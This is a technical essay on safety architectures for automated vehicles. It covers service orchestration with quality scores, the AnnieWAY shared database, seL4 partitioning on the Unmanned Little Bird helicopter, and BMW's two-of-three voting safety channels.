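In UNICARagil, services sent information about the quality of their data with the data. A message type alone can't show, for example, that low sun has half blinded a camera. If a sensor module detected that its performance had dropped, other services could choose a different route or start a safe stop. The follow-up project, AUTOtech.agil, set out to attach a "quality vector", a set of performance measurements, to the output of every service.

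The most useful measurement for a pedestrian detector would be the probability that it has just missed someone. The vehicle cannot measure this directly, because it would have to know who was there. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) suggest substitutes, using a pedestrian crossing as an example. Engineers can run several separately trained networks and measure how much they disagree, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. The time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed also help, since detection quality depends on them.

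These substitutes can raise false warnings and also miss real failures. Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in 1,000 of 100,000 images, and the networks disagree strongly in 70 per cent of those cases but also in 5 per cent of the images where detection succeeds. The quality vector then raises 5,650 warnings, of which only 700, or 12 per cent, accompany a real miss. The other 300 misses get a good quality score. A vehicle that slowed down at every warning would do so often, and would still sometimes drive on towards a pedestrian it had not detected.

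### Losing a detection service at 50 km/h

Suppose the camera-based detector in a front sensor module crashes on a city street. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* describes how an orchestrator in such a system assembles a chain of services, working backwards from the last one until it reaches a service that requires nothing, such as a camera. Applied to the UNICARagil vehicles, the reconfiguration would go roughly as follows:

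1. The detector's object list stops arriving, and monitoring reports the loss.
2. The orchestrator starts from the trajectory controller, which requires a trajectory. The planner still guarantees one, but it requires a model of the surroundings, and that model now lacks an object list from the front.
3. The orchestrator looks for another service that guarantees an object list. It finds a paused detector that works from lidar data.
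4. It checks that the lidar is available and that a computer has room for the new detector, then starts the detector and connects it.
5. The new object list arrives with a lower quality score because this detector has a shorter range. The planner reduces speed.
6. If the orchestrator finds no suitable replacement, the vehicle changes to its safe-halt mode and the brainstem stops it using the platform's own sensors.

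If monitoring waits for three missing messages at intervals of 0.1 seconds, the new detector needs 0.5 seconds to start, and its first list takes another 0.1 seconds, the switch takes 0.9 seconds. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 12.5 metres in that time without a complete view ahead. These figures are illustrative. A detector that was already running would save most of the delay, and Kampmann's orchestrator can create such redundant services when needed.

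Step 5 matters as much as the reconnection. Both detectors send the same type of message, so without the quality score the planner might continue at a speed that suited only the camera. If a detector misses a pedestrian, every requirement stays connected, so this sequence does not start and only a quality measurement could prompt the vehicle to react.

In UNICARagil, a state machine limited what the orchestrator could do. Engineers defined the operating modes in advance: automated driving, control from a remote centre, safe halt and manual driving. *Integration of a Vehicle Operating Mode Management into UNICARagil's Automotive Service-oriented Software* (Jatzkowski, Stolte and colleagues, 2021) argues that a vehicle needs a central decision unit to settle which mode is responsible for driving. AUTOtech.agil's researchers hoped to replace the fixed state machine with software that works out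 the necessary transitions itself. This would let the vehicle cope with more kinds of failure, but engineers can test a short list of transitions much more thoroughly than a set that the software generates on the road.

### How AUTOSAR Adaptive differs

Carmakers are more likely to encounter service orientation in the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform than in ASOA. Van Kempen and colleagues consider the two similarly flexible, but note that the Adaptive Platform's timing is less predictable than that of AUTOSAR's older Classic Platform. Klüner and colleagues observed in 2024 that modern vehicle middleware of this kind did not yet dominate the market.

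A major difference from AUTOSAR is that ASOA's orchestrator connects the services. *CARISMA* (2024), which proposes another service architecture for cars, describes how AUTOSAR applications query a registry of available services and open the connections themselves. Central control gives an assessor one place to check which detector feeds the planner in each mode. With a registry, some of this information is in the individual applications, but there is no orchestrator whose failure could block every reconfiguration.

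AUTOSAR has also adopted System-Level Logical Execution Time, a method that could make services on both its platforms more predictable. Engineers give each computation a fixed interval, and its result becomes available only when the interval ends. If a detector needs between 30 and 70 milliseconds, they might set the interval to 80 milliseconds, so that the planner always receives data of the same age. This adds some delay. A result that is ready after 50 milliseconds waits another 30, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.4 metres.

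### Approving modules instead of the whole vehicle

Interchangeable services make the whole vehicle laborious to test. If six functions each have three possible services, the orchestrator could assemble 3⁶ = 729 combinations from 18 services. Adding a fourth service for one function, such as a new detector, would create 243 more. Under modular safety approval, engineers would test the new detector against its own requirements and keep the existing evidence for the other 18 services.

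The idea resembles design by contract, a programming method in which each part states what it assumes about its inputs and what it promises in return. In logical notation, with A for assumptions and G for promises, a new service can replace an old one if:

A(old) ⇒ A(new) and G(new) ⇒ G(old)

The new service must not need stronger assumptions than the old one, and its guarantees must be at least as strong. A detector that needs 30 images a second assumes too much if the contract specifies only 20. Each service's guarantees must also satisfy the next service's assumptions, and all the guarantees together must make the vehicle safe.

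In *Ansätze für eine modulare Absicherung hochautomatisierter Fahrzeuge*, a dissertation from the project, Klamann (2024) bases a safety argument on three claims: engineers can specify a module as fully as a complete system, the module's tests are complete and valid, and breaking down vehicle requirements into module requirements introduces no errors. Work on the UNICARagil vehicles showed that each claim can easily be false.

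The engineers found that modules used different definitions of the yaw angle, the direction in which the vehicle points. Matching message types did not reveal this gap in the interface specification. Experts also tested the trajectory controller on circles of various sizes because they expected sideways acceleration to be the main difficulty, but the largest errors came at the entrance to the circle, where the vehicle's rotation changed abruptly. A third problem was that the planner and controller could both work as specified and still produce different positions for the vehicle, because the planner used camera data while the controller used satellite positioning and motion sensors. The engineers had to add a missing function to correct the offset.

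Klamann addresses incomplete interfaces with a detailed description called S2I2. It covers how a module behaves at its interfaces, what influences it in its surroundings and how it affects them. Klamann used the UNICARagil vehicle to show that such a description can prevent some faults before integration.

It is hard to know when a description is detailed enough. In *A System’s Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues analyse a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph while a parked van hides two people. Perception could correctly report that it detects no pedestrians, and the planner could correctly maintain speed on what appears to be a clear road. To prevent a collision, the perception contract must cover areas the sensors cannot see, and the planner's contract must require a speed that allows for someone emerging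 from them. For this reason, they treat safety as a property of the whole vehicle.

### The pedestrian detector's contract

Engineers can specify a maximum permitted deviation for a trajectory controller and test against it. A detector's specification has to be statistical, for example that it finds pedestrians within 50 metres in 99 per cent of images. Two detectors can both meet this specification and pose very different dangers. One misses many different people, but each only in isolated images, so the tracker fills the gaps. The other misses one person in a hundred in every image. The second could replace the first under the contract, because the contract doesn't state that the tracker relies on misses being brief.

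Engineers could add a limit on consecutive misses, then limits for children, wheelchair users, rain and darkness. But van Kempen and colleagues acknowledge that the project's interface definition has a gap because it relies on what experts know.

One response is to derive the contract partly from data. *Towards a Data-Based Interface Definition to Support a Modular Safety Approval* (2024) combines several methods for doing this and applies them to a vehicle with a modular architecture, though only in simulation and for a reduced set of driving conditions. Data can reveal a dependency that no expert suspected, such as the tracker's reliance on misses being brief, but only if the recorded or simulated drives include situations where the dependency matters.

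Contracts also become difficult when prediction and planning depend on each other, which Ullrich and colleagues identify as a limit of modular assurance. Modular approval is therefore most convincing for components such as brakes and controllers, whose requirements engineers can state in physical quantities. For a learned detector, module tests can rule out many bad replacements with little effort, but engineers still have to test the whole chain before accepting a replacement.

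AUTOtech.agil's development process includes such tests. Its tools build and check each service separately, then place it in a registry of "unverified" services. Simulations run sets of services together, and only sets that behave as intended move on to further trials such as road tests. Van Kempen and colleagues explain that services can behave unpredictably in combination. They present the process as a way to reach a mature prototype, not as a complete safety assurance method.

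### What the projects demonstrated

In July 2021, van Kempen and colleagues reported that the hardware for all four UNICARagil vehicles existed, but the automated driving software was not yet integrated. In May 2023, the consortium demonstrated the vehicles and a control room that coordinated them as a fleet and could take over remotely if an automated function failed. The demonstration is good evidence that teams at many institutions can build working vehicles around a common service architecture. The overview published in October 2023 gives no failure rates or switching times, so it offers little evidence that reconfiguration makes driving safer.

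AUTOtech.agil began in October 2022 with about €25 million in funding. It added industry partners, which UNICARagil had largely left out, including Mercedes-Benz, Bosch and ZF. It also extended the architecture to roadside sensors, control rooms and cloud computers. A vehicle could then use services running outside it, but these depended on a radio link. FAU's *Successful completion of autotech.agil* (2025) describes work on planning methods that account for uncertainty, which a planner needs in order to use quality vectors.

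At the final event on 11 September 2025, TU Darmstadt demonstrated automated driving at low speed with the family car from UNICARagil. Schubert and colleagues report that coordination was a central challenge throughout the project, and that it was often unclear which information each group needed about the quality measurements and their interfaces. They propose that coordinators collect safety requirements from one side and knowledge of how each function can fail from the other, and record why each measurement is in the interface.

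## Blackboard design: the shared database of the AnnieWAY car

The UNICARagil orchestrator connects each service to a particular supplier of data. In a blackboard design, every module instead reads from one shared store and writes its results back, so developers can write a module without knowing which others exist. The style comes from speech recognition research in the 1970s. AnnieWAY, a driverless Volkswagen Passat from 2007, used a similar store for nearly everything its software perceived and planned.

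### Hearsay-II and its scheduler

Hearsay-II, a program from Carnegie-Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences correctly. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) explains that the main difficulty was uncertainty at every stage. A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" at one point in a sentence and "brings" from "rings" at another already has four candidate phrases.

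The program's blackboard had several levels, from short segments of sound through syllables and words up to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis, for example that a certain word occupied a certain stretch of the recording, and had a credibility rating. Rival hypotheses about the same stretch could coexist on the blackboard. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*, which describes the same design, adds that explicit links between hypotheses recorded the inferences behind them.

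Each specialist program, called a knowledge source, had an action and a condition that described the blackboard entries it could use. One program proposed words that fitted the syllables, typically about 50 for each syllable position. Another predicted which words could come before or after a phrase, and a third compared those predictions with the sound. Phoneticians and linguists could write their programs separately because the programs interacted only through the blackboard.

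A monitor watched the blackboard for changes and queued any knowledge source that might be able to use them. A scheduler then estimated how much each waiting action would contribute and ran the most promising one. The program could therefore work on the neighbours of a very credible word before dealing with the rest of the sentence.

This flexibility required a lot of computation. When the researchers tried to pass a specialist's internal steps through the blackboard, the attempt either failed or made the program intolerably slow, so most specialists kept private data structures. Choosing the next action also took time. HARPY, another Carnegie-Mellon program, combined all permitted sentences into one large network and searched it directly, which was faster for a task with such a restricted language.

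### AnnieWAY's real-time database

The DARPA Urban Challenge was a race through a mock town in California, in traffic that included both driverless and human-driven cars. Kammel, Ziegler and colleagues report in *Team AnnieWAY's Autonomous System for the DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* that 89 teams entered and 11 reached the final. AnnieWAY, built by a team led from Karlsruhe, was one of the finalists. A single computer ran all the car's perception and planning, and a separate controller operated the steering, throttle and brakes.

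The processes on the main computer exchanged data through KogMo-RTDB, an entirely in-memory database. According to Werling, Goebl and colleagues (2008), in *A Hardware and Software Framework for Cognitive Automobiles*, every process connected to the database and not to other processes. A process inserted its data as a timestamped object and updated the object when it had new data. The database notified waiting readers of each update, much as publish-subscribe messaging does, but also kept the object for processes that needed it later.

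Each tracked obstacle had its own object in the database. The tracker updated these objects ten times a second, once per turn of the main lidar, and removed an object when it lost track of the obstacle. The planner read the objects and wrote a path to the database, and a bridge program forwarded the path to the controller.

The database also kept earlier versions of each object for an adjustable period, so a process working on lidar points could look up where the car had been when they were measured. Keeping several versions can also stop readers from blocking writers. The tracker can store a new version while the planner is still reading the previous one, whereas the Chalmers lane-following function had to lock its single shared image. The history has to be long enough for the slowest reader, or the writer may reuse the memory before that reader has finished.

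Werling and colleagues measured 8.3 microseconds to update an object, 6.4 to retrieve one and 29.6 for a complete exchange between two processes. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.4 millimetres in 29.6 microseconds and 1.4 metres during one turn of the lidar. The database therefore added almost nothing to the reaction time. But these are single figures, given without a maximum or the computer's load, so they can't support a guaranteed limit on the delay. Exchanges between several computers would also take longer.

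The central store also made testing easier. A recorder could log every change to every object, and engineers could replay selected objects into a second database to test a revised module on the same input. After an accident, an investigator could use the log to see which obstacles were available to the planner and when.

### How AnnieWAY differed from a blackboard

AnnieWAY had the shared data store of a blackboard system but little of its control mechanism. It had no scheduler to compare what the lane detector and the obstacle tracker could contribute and choose which should run. Data followed a mostly fixed route from sensors through perception and planning to vehicle control. A state machine chose the car's driving behaviour, such as following a lane or waiting at a junction, but did not affect the order of the perception work.

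The tracker also published an obstacle to the database only when its confidence in that obstacle was above a threshold. It raised the confidence each time it observed the obstacle and lowered it each time it failed to. Other modules therefore could not strengthen a weak candidate, whereas specialists in Hearsay-II could, because weak hypotheses were on the blackboard. AnnieWAY had some protection against unpublished obstacles, because a collision-avoidance layer checked the planned path against a separate map of occupied ground.

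Both departures suit a car. Engineers can time and test a fixed flow of data much more easily than a scheduler that changes the order of work with every scene. The result is better described as a shared world model than as a full blackboard.

### Combining weak evidence about one scene

Perception in traffic has much in common with recognising speech. Suppose a camera detector finds a faint pedestrian beside a van at dusk, a lidar detector finds a narrow upright shape in the same place, and the map shows a crossing there. None of these clues is conclusive alone. Erman and colleagues argue that several kinds of knowledge together can often identify the most credible explanation, even if each rules out only a few alternatives. The evidence can arrive in any order, and a detector with nothing to add need not produce any output.

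A blackboard also allows expectations to guide the search. Hearsay-II predicted a word and then checked the sound for it. In a car, a prediction module could post the possibility that a child will follow a ball into the road, and the camera detector would then re-examine that part of the image with a lower threshold.

In Tempe, Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. A blackboard might have helped, because it could have held "vehicle", "bicycle" and "pedestrian" as rival hypotheses about a single track and kept the history when the leading hypothesis changed.

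### One pedestrian entry, two detectors

The benefits depend on how modules change shared entries. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector both update one entry for a possible pedestrian. The entry starts with a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to odds, p / (1 − p), of 1. The camera's evidence multiplies the odds by 4 and the lidar's by 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should become 12, a probability of 0.92, which is above the planner's braking threshold of 0.9.

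| Sequence | Final probability | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| One detector reads and writes, then the other does | 0.92 | Brakes |
| Both read 0.5, and the camera detector writes last | 0.80 | Continues |
| Both read 0.5, and the lidar detector writes last | 0.75 | Continues |

When both detectors read the old value, whichever writes last erases the other's update. Neither detector has malfunctioned, and every value in the store is plausible. The error might appear only when the computer is busy, so repeated tests could miss it. A lock held throughout each detector's read and write would prevent the loss, though a crash could leave the entry locked, as at Chalmers.

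Even with locks, the same evidence can be counted more than once. If the camera detector updates the entry after each of three nearly identical images of a life-size advertising figure, the odds rise to 64 and the probability to 0.98, with no support from the lidar. Detectors that read each other's results can also make the evidence circular. If the camera detector lowers its threshold because the lidar has already raised the entry's probability, its confirmation comes partly from the lidar.

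A safer rule is to let only one process write to each entry. Werling and colleagues describe a procedure in which the process that inserts an object also updates it. Under this rule, the two detectors would keep separate entries, and a fusion process would write a third. This removes the conflict over writing, but someone still has to choose how to combine the results.

For its map of occupied ground, AnnieWAY used the most pessimistic rule:

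p(cell) = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

Here each p is one sensor's estimate of the probability that a 15-centimetre-square cell contains an obstacle. The estimates relied partly on models the team had trained. The maximum is the same whatever order the estimates are combined in, and counting an estimate twice doesn't raise it. In the pedestrian example, however, the result would be 0.80, because agreement between the detectors doesn't raise the maximum either. The planner would need a lower threshold to brake, which would cause more false alarms.

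During the race final, a phantom obstacle in the left lane forced AnnieWAY to back up before it could continue. The rule for combining sensors probably did not cause this false alarm, since the team had removed two of the three laser scanners by then.

### Old entries and hidden readers

An entry can also stay in the database after it is out of date. If a process died, AnnieWAY's database kept its objects for a set time, with five seconds given as an example, so that the car could still follow its last planned path in an emergency. In five seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7 metres, enough to cross two lanes. A planner that used the preserved entry without checking its age could brake for the pedestrian's old position and ignore the current one.

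Deletion causes a different problem. If two detectors share an entry and the lidar detector deletes it when the pedestrian passes behind a parked car, the camera detector may have to create a new one without her earlier positions. This would repeat the loss of history that affected Uber's car.

Some dependencies are harder to find. AnnieWAY's collision-avoidance layer examined possible paths only as far as the first tracked obstacle, because it was meant for obstacles the tracker had missed, such as rocks and kerbs. A change to the tracker could therefore change how far ahead the layer searched. Werling and colleagues present easy replacement as an advantage, since the other modules can run unchanged if a new module writes the same kinds of object. But the new module's objects can contain different errors, as with a retrained detector in Apollo.

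To judge what a new detector might affect, an assessor needs to know which processes read the pedestrian entry. If any process may read any object, the declared connections do not show this. Engineers can restrict each process to a list of permitted objects or log every access during tests, though a log will miss a process that runs only in rare situations.

### When the database stops

A crash of the database would have cut off every perception and planning process in AnnieWAY at once. To guard against this, the team ran a watchdog outside the database that regularly tried to connect to it. If the attempt failed, the watchdog shut down the software and triggered emergency braking without going through the database. The separate controller would also stop the car if it received no valid data for a certain time.

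Another watchdog read the objects' timestamps to find processes that had died or fallen behind, and could restart them. Werling and colleagues note that it could also have checked the objects' contents. A shared store makes this check convenient because one program can compare the tracked obstacles, the occupied ground and the planned path.

AnnieWAY drove in the final without a collision until a software exception in one of its modules, which Kammel and colleagues do not name, stopped it. Separate processes and automatic restarts were not enough to keep the car going. Stopping was safe on a closed course, but a car that stops in its lane on a motorway is a hazard.

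In a production car, engineers would have to develop the database to the ASIL of the strictest function that relied on it, or add protection that lets the modules reading it detect corrupted and missing entries. They also could not treat two detectors as independent for ASIL decomposition if one database failure could remove both results. A second database that copied the first would help if the hardware failed, but it would also copy any wrong entries.

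### Relatives in current vehicles

No documented vehicle system from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a full blackboard, with shared hypotheses and a scheduler that chooses among specialist modules, under this or another name. Parts of the design are still in use. The middleware that researchers tested with Autoware in 2025 keeps the newest data in shared memory, as KogMo-RTDB did, but only transports data. UNICARagil's planner uses a common model of the surroundings, but the sensor modules send their results to a fusion step instead of revising one another's hypotheses.

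Erman and colleagues expected flexible scheduling to lose its advantage wherever someone found a good direct method for the same task. In cars, neural networks that process camera and lidar data together are probably such a method. They can learn to combine weak evidence without a scheduler, but other modules cannot readily interpret or correct the internal values they use to do it.

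## Microkernel design: the Unmanned Little Bird helicopter

Modules that share a data store can corrupt each other's data. In an operating system built on a microkernel, each process can reach only its own memory and the communication channels its designers gave it. Engineers tested this kind of separation on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The tests were part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA to make vehicles withstand cyberattacks. Partitions that confine an attacker also confine many accidental faults, so the results are relevant to freedom from interference in cars.

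### Moving the mission software into partitions

The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and manages a camera. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++ code and ran on Linux. In 2013 a red team of professional testers broke into the helicopter's software within an hour and could have crashed the aircraft or sent it wherever they liked.

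Boeing's engineers moved the mission software onto seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a slightly simplified account of the steps:

1. The engineers put the whole application, including Linux, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no protection by itself, because a fault in one part of the application could still reach the rest.
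2. They split the application into two virtual machines, one for the ground-station link and one for camera-based navigation. A separate component handled the network, and only narrow channels connected the three.
3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management software as small components that run directly on seL4. For these they used Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in its virtual machine.
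4. They assessed the whole system, taking into account how far they could trust each component and what it could reach.

According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, seL4 was running on the helicopter's hardware by March 2014 and flew successfully in July 2015.

HACMS was not an AI project, but the camera software on the small quadcopter used in its early tests had much the same role as a neural network in a car. The software only drew boxes around objects of a chosen colour. It ran on a large, unverified operating system and sent information to smaller, more critical software.

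### Giving testers control of the camera partition

For the final assessment, the Red Team received all the code and documentation, and full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, but could not get from there into the other partitions. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while the testers attacked it through the camera software and an infected USB device. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely and the pilot did not touch the controls. In its final report, the Red Team found no breaches of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed, and described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack".

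The mission manager was the critical software that shared a computer with the camera. Flight control ran on the other computer under VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system without proofs comparable to seL4's. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between flight control and the outside world. The test therefore shows that seL4 protected the mission manager and the commands it passed on. A central car computer is harder to protect if perception and braking run on the same chip, because they also compete for its resources.

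### What the proofs cover and assume

The main proof about seL4 establishes functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code does only what its formal specification allows. Further proofs show that a component running on the kernel can never gain more rights than the access policy gives it, and cannot read or change another component's data without permission. For example, if the policy lets the camera software interact with the mission manager only by sending it messages, the camera software can affect only the manager's message buffer and whether the manager is waiting for a message. For some processors, a separate proof covers the compiled kernel, so engineers do not have to trust the compiler.

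*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that the first correctness proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. Proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The helicopter's original mission software was about ten times as long, so if its specification were also ten times as large, a proof would take more than 1,100 person-years. Proving a small kernel correct and using it to confine everything else takes far less work.

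The proofs also rest on assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists most of them. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a single processor core.

| Assumption or gap | Consequence for a car |
|---|---|
| Devices that access memory directly do not misbehave | Graphics processors do this, so the computer needs extra hardware, called an IOMMU, to restrict the addresses they can use |
| About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | Engineers have to rely on manual review for this code |
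| The hardware works as described | A faulty chip can still alter a brake request |
| The kernel runs on one core | Central car computers have several, and the proof for a version with a separate kernel on each core is unfinished |

The proofs also do not cover every processor and configuration. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, but when *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* was published, the complete set of proofs applied only to a 32-bit Arm architecture. If Boeing kept the original processor, the kernel was flight-tested on hardware that the complete set of proofs did not cover. The share of supported Arm platforms with proofs later rose from 13 to 90 per cent in a year, according to the seL4 (2025) summit abstracts. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

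Mixed criticality, which means running software with different safety requirements on the same computer, also requires control over processor time. In *MCS Safety* (2026), Heiser explains how a version of seL4 gives each task a budget of C units of time in every period T. Suppose a critical control loop needs 20 milliseconds of computing every 100 milliseconds, and a less critical network driver has to interrupt it often to avoid losing data. If the driver may use at most 2 microseconds in every 10, the loop finishes in about:

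20 / (1 − 2/10) = 25 ms

Without a budget, a faulty driver could delay the loop indefinitely. Proofcraft proved this version functionally correct in June 2026, but only for RISC-V processors. Its engineers still have to extend the proof to 64-bit Arm.

### Perception and braking on one car computer

Some cars have more than 100 separate control units, and manufacturers are moving their functions onto a few central computers. One of the studies reviewed by Mauser and colleagues proposes Linux for object detection and a small real-time operating system for actuation, much like the split on the Little Bird's mission computer. Another puts safety-critical tasks and system monitoring on a real-time system and the heavy computing on Linux.

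Reserving processor cores for particular software makes timing more predictable but wastes capacity, since work cannot move from a busy core to an idle one. The review included only peer-reviewed work, and Mauser and colleagues warn that its account of industry may be out of date.

The Chinese carmaker NIO already sells cars that use seL4. Qu (2024), the head of its platform software team, reports in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* that the ONVO L60 went into mass production in September 2024 with an seL4-based system called SkyOS-M. The development team grew from two or three people to about 40, partly because seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. At that time NIO used the system to control body functions, and automated driving was only a long-term aim.

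NIO's engineers are also working on restarting services after a crash. At the 2025 seL4 summit, they explained that a device driver is easy to restart, but a service that keeps information about its users is not. An object tracker would have the same problem, because it would lose a pedestrian's earlier positions when it restarted.

NVIDIA's DRIVE OS, now called Halos Core, is closer to the problem of running driving AI beside safety functions. Its hypervisor can run Linux or QNX, a commercial real-time operating system, in virtual machines. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) describes the version for NVIDIA's Orin chip as built on a proprietary microkernel. An independent laboratory repeated the developer's tests, spent three weeks trying to break in and found no exploitable vulnerability. The hypervisor reached security level EAL4+ on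 a scale that ends at EAL7. Its certified features include isolation in memory but not in time.

NVIDIA reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified configurations with QNX as conforming to the ASIL D safety level. A carmaker can use such certificates in the platform part of its safety case, but it needs separate evidence that its neural networks detect pedestrians.

A plug-in core, the other kind of "microkernel", does not provide this protection by itself. Apollo's configurable choice of camera detectors is close to this plug-in style. *Automotive Operating System and AIOS Integration Research Report, 2025* (2025) uses the term for a later stage of AI integration, in which a car's operating system calls large language models as "microkernel modular components". It places most carmakers at earlier stages in the first half of 2025, with AI in their applications and some in their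 middleware.

### Contention for memory, caches and graphics processors

A memory partition limits which addresses a program can use, but not how heavily the program uses the hardware behind them. When a graphics processor runs a large neural network, it may read billions of bytes per second from the same memory chips that hold the braking software's data. The braking software can then have to wait for its data, even if the partition permits every access.

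*Ripple* (2026) measured this effect on NVIDIA's GB10, a chip on which the main and graphics processors share memory. While the graphics processor's data fitted in its own cache (a small, fast store), a program on the main processor could read about 150 gigabytes per second from memory. When the graphics processor's data spilled into shared memory, the program's rate fell by 43 per cent, to about 85 gigabytes per second. The program's use of the cache hardly changed, so the two processors were competing for memory bandwidth. The available settings for processor cores and graphics priorities could not change the graphics processor's share of that bandwidth.

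At those rates, a task that only read memory would take 17.6 milliseconds instead of 10. A car at 50 km/h travels only about 10 centimetres in the extra time, but a controller with a 15-millisecond deadline would miss it every time. GB10 is not a vehicle computer, so the size of the slowdown may differ in a car. In the same experiment, a calculation that used no memory traffic kept its full speed. This suggests that engineers can protect the braking function by making it small enough to work mostly from its core's private cache, or by giving it a separate processor with its own memory.

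Dividing the shared caches helps less reliably. In *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) tested, on three chips including Orin, a hardware feature that splits a cache into up to four parts. The feature protected time-critical programs, but how well depended on what the competing software did and how intensively. One reason is that some large writes bypass this cache and go towards main memory, where the partitions have no effect. Orin also has another cache beyond this one that the feature does not divide.

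Graphics processors need their own controls because seL4's time budgets limit only the main processor. On NVIDIA's small Jetson boards, *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that the total time spent launching graphics work and rescheduling processor threads grew with the number of networks running at once. By contrast, *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) found no interference on a larger board when the processes ran ResNet18, an image-recognition network too small to use the hardware fully. A timing test with a small network may therefore be a poor guide to the timing of a larger replacement, even if the partitions stay the same.

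### An isolated detector can still be wrong

A microkernel can stop a faulty pedestrian detector from overwriting the brake request, but it does not protect against an object list that omits a pedestrian. The access policy permits the message, so the kernel delivers it intact and the car does not brake, even though every proof about the kernel still holds.

On the Little Bird too, an attacker who controlled the camera partition could still send false data to the mission manager, so the mission manager checked the data before using it. Software can reject a route through forbidden airspace with only a map, but it needs another sensor, such as radar, to detect a pedestrian missing from the camera data.

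*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) combines HACMS-style partitions with a program that checks messages inside a drone. The program can stop harmful messages that look normal, and the partitions make it harder for compromised software to send messages by a route that avoids the checks.

How much a partition can contribute depends on the safety requirement. A small, isolated function can meet a requirement to carry out the driver's brake command on time, whatever the detector does. But a requirement to brake for pedestrians also applies to the detector if the detector is the function's only source of information about them, and moving the detector to a less critical partition then does not lower its ASIL. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method brings diminishing returns when a property depends on large components that have to be trusted, and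 a neural network that has to find every pedestrian is such a component.

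## Redundant channels with voting: BMW's Personal Pilot L3

A car whose pedestrian detector can be wrong needs other sources of information and a rule for what to do when the sources conflict. BMW built its Personal Pilot L3 around such a rule. The system drove a 7 Series through motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It operated at SAE Level 3, so the driver could look away from the road but had to take over when the car requested it.

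*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the system's development and regulatory approval. The team, which includes BMW engineers, warns that its examples sacrifice realism for clarity, especially in the numbers, so the figures illustrate the method and do not show how well BMW's sensors perform.

### One comfort channel and three safety channels

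In the paper's simplified design, a comfort channel normally drives the car. Three safety channels run beside it, one using the camera, one the radar and one the lidar. Each safety channel works in the same way:

1. A tracker built on neural networks estimates the position and speed of objects ahead.
2. The channel uses an estimate of the lane to determine whether an object is in the car's path.
3. A safety check compares the distance to the object with a minimum that depends on speed. If the object is too close, the channel requests emergency braking.

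A voter calls for emergency braking when at least two of the three channels request it. An arbiter applies the brakes unless the comfort channel has already responded strongly enough. In the slightly more complicated production system, the comfort channel combines data from all the sensors, and the car switches to a safe fallback trajectory when it violates the limits computed by two or more safety channels. Werling and colleagues note the resemblance to doer/checker/fallback designs.

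This arrangement mostly confines the uncertain, learned part of each safety channel to its tracker. The safety checks, the voter and the arbiter are simple enough that the paper assumes they work exactly as specified. The comfort channel can be as complex as a smooth ride requires, because the safety argument does not depend on it.

The minimum distance for a stationary obstacle is:

d = v² / 2a + vT + e

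Here v is the car's speed, a its deceleration, T the reaction delay and e a margin for control errors. At 60 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s², a delay of half a second and a margin of 1 metre, the distance is about 29 metres. Braking begins once two of the three channels have triggered, so the vote takes the median of the three trigger distances.

Suppose the camera channel detects a stopped car at 60 metres, the lidar channel detects it at 22 metres, and the radar channel misses it. The vote then triggers at 22 metres. The automated car travels another 8 metres before it starts to brake, then hits the stopped car at about 33 km/h. A model that recorded only whether each channel detected the car would treat this late detection as a complete failure and overstate the harm.

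### Why three channels

With two channels, engineers have to choose which hazard to guard against. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one clear scene in 1,000, and that the errors are independent:

| Rule for braking | Missed braking | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two channels | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
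| Both of two channels | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two of three channels | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

The third channel makes it possible to reduce both hazards at once, because no single error can cause or prevent braking.

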